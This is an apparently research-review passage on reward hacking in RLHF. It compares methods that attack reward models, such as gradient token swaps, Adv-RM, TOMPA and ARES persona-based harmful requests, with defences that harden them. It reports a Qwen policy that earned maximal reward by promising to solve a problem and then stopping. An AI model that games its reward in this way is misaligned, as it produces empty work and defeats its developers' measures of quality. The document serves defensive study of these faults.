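Only the Qwen model went through all three tests, and on it the gradient attack and the trained policy gave opposite results. The attack's optimised tokens lowered the score instead of raising it, from 0.658 to 0.437, even on the eight solutions used for the search. A developer who took this as a worst-case bound would have called the reward model robust. Yet the policy reached a reward of 1.0 within 100 training steps by writing a single sentence that promised to solve the problem and then stopping.

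The gradient attack could only insert tokens between the question and a flawed solution. Qwen scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, so the mistake kept the score down whatever tokens were inserted. The policy could exploit the reward model by leaving out the mathematics, which the gradient attack could not do despite its full access to the weights.

This exploit was probably easy to reach. Suppose the untrained policy opens one answer in 20 with that sentence, and one in 1,000 of those answers ends there. That answer then has a probability of one in 20,000, a surprisal of about 10 nats, compared with 1,340 for the string used to attack Starling. Best-of-*n* with several tens of thousands of samples would probably have found it, and so might a person who asked how the reward model scores an answer that makes no claims.

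Tiwari and colleagues' policy also had little chance of earning reward by solving problems correctly. The problems came from AIME, a difficult mathematics contest, and the policy's accuracy stayed between 0 and 4 per cent. A policy that could solve more of them might have earned reward that way and taken longer to start using exploits. The experiment covers just two training runs, but the Qwen result shows that a policy can still exploit a reward model when a gradient attack on it has failed.

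### Rating the attackers

A developer can measure reachability with the initial policy and the reward model. The policy gives the log-probability of any attack text in one pass, and the reward model shows how much higher the text scores than an ordinary answer. Dividing this score difference by how many nats less likely the text is than the ordinary answer gives the largest β at which a policy would gain by writing it. This value is about 0.002 for the string used to attack Starling. It would be 0.07 for a single sentence that is 10 nats less likely than an ordinary answer and scores 0.7 points higher. The measure does not account for whether training can find a path to the text.

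Only the Starling string has a published log-probability among the attacks compared here, so most of the ratings in the second column are estimates based on the kind of text each attacker writes. Readable text can still be improbable. For example, if the initial policy omits any one punctuation mark with a probability of 1 in 50, leaving out all 40 marks in an answer lowers its log-probability by up to 156 nats, though later omissions become more likely once the pattern is established.

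| Attacker | Probability of its texts under the initial policy | Faults it tends to find | Learns across prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token swaps | Usually extremely low; about 10 nats per token in the measured case | High scores for odd strings, sometimes a simple feature such as bold type | No, unless the search optimises one string for many prompts |
| Character and word edits | Low, and lower with each edit | Tolerance of misspelt or garbled wrong answers | No |
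| Prompted rewriters | Fairly high | Preferences for tone, length and layout | Usually no |
| Best-of-*n* sampling | High, since the initial policy writes every text | Mild faults in ordinary answers, which training could exploit early | No |
| Adv-RM | Mixed: probably higher for repeated prompts than for missing punctuation or gibberish | Faults that a second reward model doesn't share | Yes |
| TOMPA | Probably very low | High scores for long, repetitive gibberish | Yes |
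| People | Mostly high | Misunderstood meaning, known biases, empty answers | Yes |
| Trial run of ordinary training | High at first, then lower as the policy moves away | Too much formatting, polished wrong answers, answers that say nothing | Yes |

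## Whether hardening against an attacker delays reward hacking

Hardening a reward model against an attacker tests how closely that attacker resembles the policy. If the attacker finds the faults that the policy would later exploit, retraining the reward model on those attacks should let the policy train for longer before real quality falls. If the attacker finds unrelated faults, real quality should fall about as soon as before.

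Suppose a reward model overrates wrong answers that lack punctuation and wrong answers in a warm tone. An attacker finds only the first fault, and retraining the reward model removes it. This delays reward hacking if the policy would otherwise have learned to drop its punctuation, because it now has to find another exploit, but not if it would have learned to use a warm tone.

A delay in reward hacking is only indirect evidence that the attacker resembles the policy, because retraining may help for other reasons. The extra data may make the reward model more accurate. They may also make it score unusual text lower generally, which would delay reward hacking whatever faults the policy was about to exploit. The lack of a delay is ambiguous too, since the attacker may have found the faults the policy exploits and the retraining may have failed to remove them.

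### Adv-RM: longer training, but hardly a better peak

To harden a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues pair each successful attack with an answer from the initial policy that the reward model scores above average. They label the initial policy's answer as chosen and the attack as rejected, without asking annotators. They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and train a new reward model from scratch. They then repeat the process against the new model. After two rounds, their attack no longer succeeded.

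The experiment on how hardening affects training used reward models and policies built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with human preferences from HelpSteer2-Preferences. Two language models and a 70-billion-parameter reward model judged the policies on 128 held-out prompts. The policy trained with the hardened reward model stayed better than the initial policy for two to three times as many steps as the policy trained with an ordinary reward model.

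In the synthetic setting, where a gold reward model measures quality, Bukharin and colleagues found that the best policy improved only slightly, but quality declined much less after the peak. Gao and colleagues' formula for the gold score would lead one to expect a larger improvement at the peak, because a lower β raises the peak as well as delaying it.

The attack pairs may explain the difference. They contrast decent answers with very bad ones, so training on them helps the reward model reject the texts that appear late in a bad run, but not tell a good answer from a slightly better one. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. A developer who can measure real quality and stop at its peak would therefore gain little from this kind of hardening, which is more useful when the peak is unknown.

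In the synthetic setting, about 1,000 attack pairs gave the best policy, and adding more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfits because the attacks are so alike. Two rounds of hardening also tripled the compute, from 224 GPU-hours on A100s for ordinary RLHF to 672. Each round added 224 GPU-hours, of which 192 went into training the attack policy.

The way the pairs are built could also explain any delay in reward hacking. In every new pair, the initial policy wrote the chosen answer and the attack policy wrote the rejected one. The reward model could therefore fit these pairs by favouring text that resembles the initial policy's, which would slow a policy's drift much as a KL penalty does. Comparing the hardened run with an ordinary run under a stronger KL penalty would help separate this effect from the repair of particular faults.

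### A baseline that needs no attacker

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) hardens a reward model using answers to unrelated prompts. If 80 per cent of the chosen answers in a dataset are the longer ones, a reward model can reach 80 per cent accuracy by counting tokens, without using the prompt. RRM adds pairs in which features such as length don't predict the label.

For the bleach prompt, the method might borrow two answers about pasta and two about tax returns. It ranks an answer written for the prompt above any borrowed answer and treats two borrowed answers as tied. The two original answers and the four borrowed ones form 15 pairs, so each original comparison can yield 14 new ones. A long, well-formatted pasta recipe loses to a short warning about toxic gas, which trains the reward model not to favor an answer for its length and formatting alone.

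The labels depend on the assumption that even a rejected answer is acceptable for its own prompt. This assumption fails in the bleach example, because the rule also ranks the dangerous "yes" above the harmless recipe.

RRM raised the RewardBench accuracy of a reward model built on Gemma-2-9b-it from 80.6 to 84.2 per cent. Liu and colleagues also trained policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to labelled answer pairs. With labels from the hardened model, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 33.5 to 52.5 per cent. But DPO doesn't score new answers as the policy changes, so these results don't show whether RRM delays overoptimisation.

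Bukharin and colleagues ran that test. In their reinforcement learning runs on real preferences, RRM was a strong baseline, but training was much more stable with Adv-RM's reward model. They also tried RRM's borrowed answers as attacks on 128 prompts, and none succeeded. Training on answers that fail as attacks can therefore make a reward model more robust, so a delay in reward hacking after hardening doesn't prove that the attacker found the faults the policy would exploit.

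Adv-RM's lead over RRM is better evidence, because it suggests that successful attacks contribute something that borrowed answers don't. But the two methods had very different budgets, since RRM has no attack policy. Bukharin and colleagues point out that developers can combine the two methods. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes another approach without an attacker, which uses generated answers to help the reward model separate the attributes that determine quality from those that merely accompany it.

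### How far a defence carries over to other attacks

A policy won't repeat an attacker's texts exactly, so hardening has to generalise. Tamber and colleagues tested whether training against one attack protects a reward model from others. At each training step they make one small change to every answer in the batch, such as a misspelling or a HotFlip swap, and penalise the reward model if the changed answer *ỹ* scores higher than the original:

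$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L} + w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big(0,\; r(x,\tilde{y}) - r(x,y)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here ℒ is the usual preference loss and *w* sets the strength of the defence. If a swap raises a score from −1.0 to −0.6, the penalty is 0.16*w*, but there is no penalty if the score falls. The method uses single changes instead of complete attacks, so it doesn't require a long search for each example.

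They also tried two other defences. Projected gradient descent (PGD) shifts the token embeddings directly, in the direction that most increases the preference loss, and trains the model to rank the answers correctly anyway. Paraphrase training asks for similar scores for an answer and its rewording. The combined defence uses simple edits, HotFlip swaps, inserted sentences and PGD. These are the results for the 3-billion-parameter reward model at medium strength:

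| Defence | Simple edits succeed | HotFlip succeeds | Masked-model swaps succeed | Inserted sentences raise the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
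| Combined | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training on HotFlip attacks cut HotFlip's success rate by 27 points and that of simple edits by almost 20. Training on simple edits cut HotFlip's success rate by only 7 points. Masked-model swaps succeeded on at least 96 per cent of answers whatever the defence.

The success rates understate the protection that HotFlip training gives against masked-model swaps. If failures were counted as 512 rounds, successful attacks took an average of about 45 rounds against the undefended model and 63 against the HotFlip-trained one. Some of the remaining successes may also be deserved, because these swaps sometimes improve an answer.

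HotFlip training barely reduced the small success rate of inserted sentences, while training on insertions nearly eliminated it and also gave some protection against simple edits. That protection may be specific to reward models, because training on insertions did almost nothing against simple edits in the retrievers that Tamber and colleagues tested. In their rerankers, which reorder search results, training on simple edits slightly raised the success rate of insertions, from 21.1 to 23.0 per cent.

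A developer who hardens a reward model against one attack and then repeats the same attack will overestimate the improvement. Tamber and colleagues note that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their hardened models against standard attacks, so the failure of the Adv-RM attack after two rounds of hardening shows only that the models resist Adv-RM.

### Policies trained against the combined reward model

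Tamber and colleagues then used reward models with the combined defence to train policies. Policies trained against the hardened models stayed closer to the initial policy, as measured by KL divergence per token. Gemini 3 Flash compared the policies' answers to prompts from two public benchmarks, with each pair presented in both orders. These comparisons involved 8-billion-parameter reward models and policies built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

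| KL coefficient | Strength of the defence | Hardened reward model's policy wins | Tie | Ordinary reward model's policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Medium | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| 0.01 | High | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| 0.02 | Medium | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| 0.02 | High | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four differences in average score are statistically significant but small. At medium strength with a coefficient of 0.01, the hardened reward model's policy won 52 per cent of the comparisons that had a winner.

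The high-strength reward model produced a better policy than the ordinary one, even though it had a worse loss on held-out comparisons. This is some evidence that robustness itself helped, since greater accuracy alone doesn't seem to explain the benefit.

It is less clear that the hardened models helped by preventing reward hacking. A weaker KL penalty gives a policy more freedom to exploit faults in the reward model, so hardening should matter more with a coefficient of 0.01 than with 0.02. But the lead was smaller with 0.01, about 4 points rather than 6 or 7, although Tamber and colleagues did not test whether this difference could be chance. Lower KL divergence is consistent with less hacking but does not prove it, because a policy may also drift less if it learns less.

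The experiment doesn't measure a delay either. At the end of training, the policies trained against the ordinary reward model still beat the initial policy, by 55.5 to 39.2 per cent with a coefficient of 0.01. A curve of real quality over the whole run would show whether they had passed their peak. Because the defence combines three kinds of altered text with PGD, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Most of the effect may have come from insertions, or from misspellings that a policy would hardly ever write.

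### REFORM: many repairs from few examples

Pathmanathan and Huang harden reward models with answers found by REFORM, which uses the reward model to guide a policy's choice of tokens. They start from the 5 per cent of training pairs with the lowest loss, which earlier work suggests influence the reward model most. For each pair, they search for a bad answer that scores too high and a good answer that scores too low. They keep the answers that reverse the ranking, then retrain on the old and new pairs together.

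The added data amount to 10 per cent of the original set in both datasets, although the text gives 5 per cent. Adding two new pairs for each selected pair would make exactly 10 per cent, but only if every search succeeded. That doesn't fit the reported success rates, so the published totals may be counts from before the filtering.

The tests used good answers that Llama 3 70B had made wordier, misspelt, or altered by repeating or capitalising harmful words. On average, the hardened reward models kept more of their correct rankings than ordinary models or models trained with RRM, which used training sets eight times the original size. Robustness to capitalisation fell slightly. These tests resemble the half of the search that looks for underrated good answers. They provide less evidence about overrated bad answers, which matter more for reward hacking.

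Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on Anthropic HH and from 68.8 to 67.0 per cent on BeaverTails. With 512 test pairs in each dataset, these drops amount to three and nine more errors. The method of retraining had a much larger effect on accuracy. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new pairs alone, its accuracy dropped to 51.5 per cent, close to guessing. Adding a penalty to keep the model's internal states near their old values raised this only to 52.3 per cent.

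Policies trained with the hardened reward model gave slightly less harmful answers on BeaverTails prompts and stayed about as readable as before. This held for DPO, choosing the best of 16 samples, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. But the PPO runs used early stopping, so they can't show whether hardening delays overoptimisation.

Pathmanathan and Huang explain the readable answers by arguing that a reward model won't steer a policy towards garbled text that the initial policy doesn't already produce. If they are right, a reward model's tolerance of garbled text poses little danger in training, and fixing it should do little to delay reward hacking.

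### ARES: repairing the reward model and the policy

*ARES*, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, attacks the reward model and the policy at the same time. A language model called the Safety Mentor combines a harmful topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic into a plausible request, for example from a forensics expert who needs a deepfake for a courtroom demonstration. It also writes a harmful answer and a safe one.

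A judge then checks whether the policy's own answer is harmful, and the reward model scores the answers. In the most serious cases, the policy writes a harmful answer and the reward model scores it highly. No one needs to argue that the policy could produce such an answer, because it has already written one.

Liang and colleagues first fine-tune the reward model on its errors, mixed with general data, and then train the policy against the repaired model. They used about 4,000 discovered cases, a policy with 1.7 billion parameters and a reward model with 4 billion. The table gives the share of answers to harmful requests that a judge rated completely safe.

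| Method | StrongReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 79% | 75% |
| Both models repaired with about 10,800 general safety pairs | 94% | 88% |
| Only the policy repaired, with 3,000 prompts from ARES | 94% | 86% |
| Both models repaired with ARES data | 97% | 95% |

Repairing both the reward model and the policy worked better than repairing only the policy, though the amounts of data differed. The difference in data probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because repairing both models with only 2,000 ARES samples gave 91 per cent on HarmBench.

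Another comparison better isolates the effect of how attacks are chosen. The repaired policy reached 95 per cent on HarmBench when the Safety Mentor favoured ingredients that had worked before, and 88 per cent when it picked them uniformly at random. This suggests that a system learns more from faults found in it than from a broad sample of harmful requests.

A second round of attacks found problems in 4.3 per cent of cases, down from 63.5 per cent. As with Adv-RM, the drop measures resistance to the same attacker. Liang and colleagues measured the final policy's safety but not how its quality changed during training. A policy could refuse every harmful request and still learn to pad its answers to harmless ones. The ARES results support repairing the reward model before training the policy on it, but don't show whether the repair delays overoptimisation.

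### The missing experiment

None of these studies hardens the same reward model separately against each kind of attacker and then compares how long policies can train before reward hacking begins. Such an experiment would make six copies of one reward model. Four would each be hardened against a different kind of attacker, a fifth would be trained on RRM's borrowed answers, and a sixth on additional ordinary comparisons. The last two would show how much of any delay comes from extra data alone.

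Each copy should get the same budget. One round of Adv-RM spends 192 processor-hours on its attack policy. Tamber and colleagues' HotFlip search takes about five minutes per answer on a faster processor, so it could cover some 2,300 answers in the same number of hours. The same budget would buy about 19 hours of human work, assuming two dollars per processor-hour and 20 dollars per hour of work. At 13 minutes per attack, the time Ziegler and colleagues' contractors took with their search tool, people would produce fewer than 90 attacks. Comparing the copies at equal cost would therefore answer a different question from comparing them at equal numbers of attacks, and both comparisons would be useful.

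Policies of perhaps 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters would then train against every copy, well past the point where quality peaks. Several sizes are needed because larger policies may exploit different faults. With three random seeds for each combination of policy size and copy, there would be 54 runs, which would take at most about 10,000 processor-hours if each run uses as many as Bukharin and colleagues' ordinary policy training. The same gold judgement should be used to measure quality throughout, and it must not have been used to choose the attacks. The main results would be how high quality peaks, and the number of steps and KL divergence at which it does.

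A developer could test likeness more directly, and with less compute, by saving the bad answers that a policy writes late in a run against the original reward model and scoring them with each hardened copy. If hardening against an attacker lowers the scores of those answers but not of equally unusual good answers, the attacker's answers probably share some of the policy's faults. If it lowers both, the reward model has mainly learned to give unfamiliar text lower scores.
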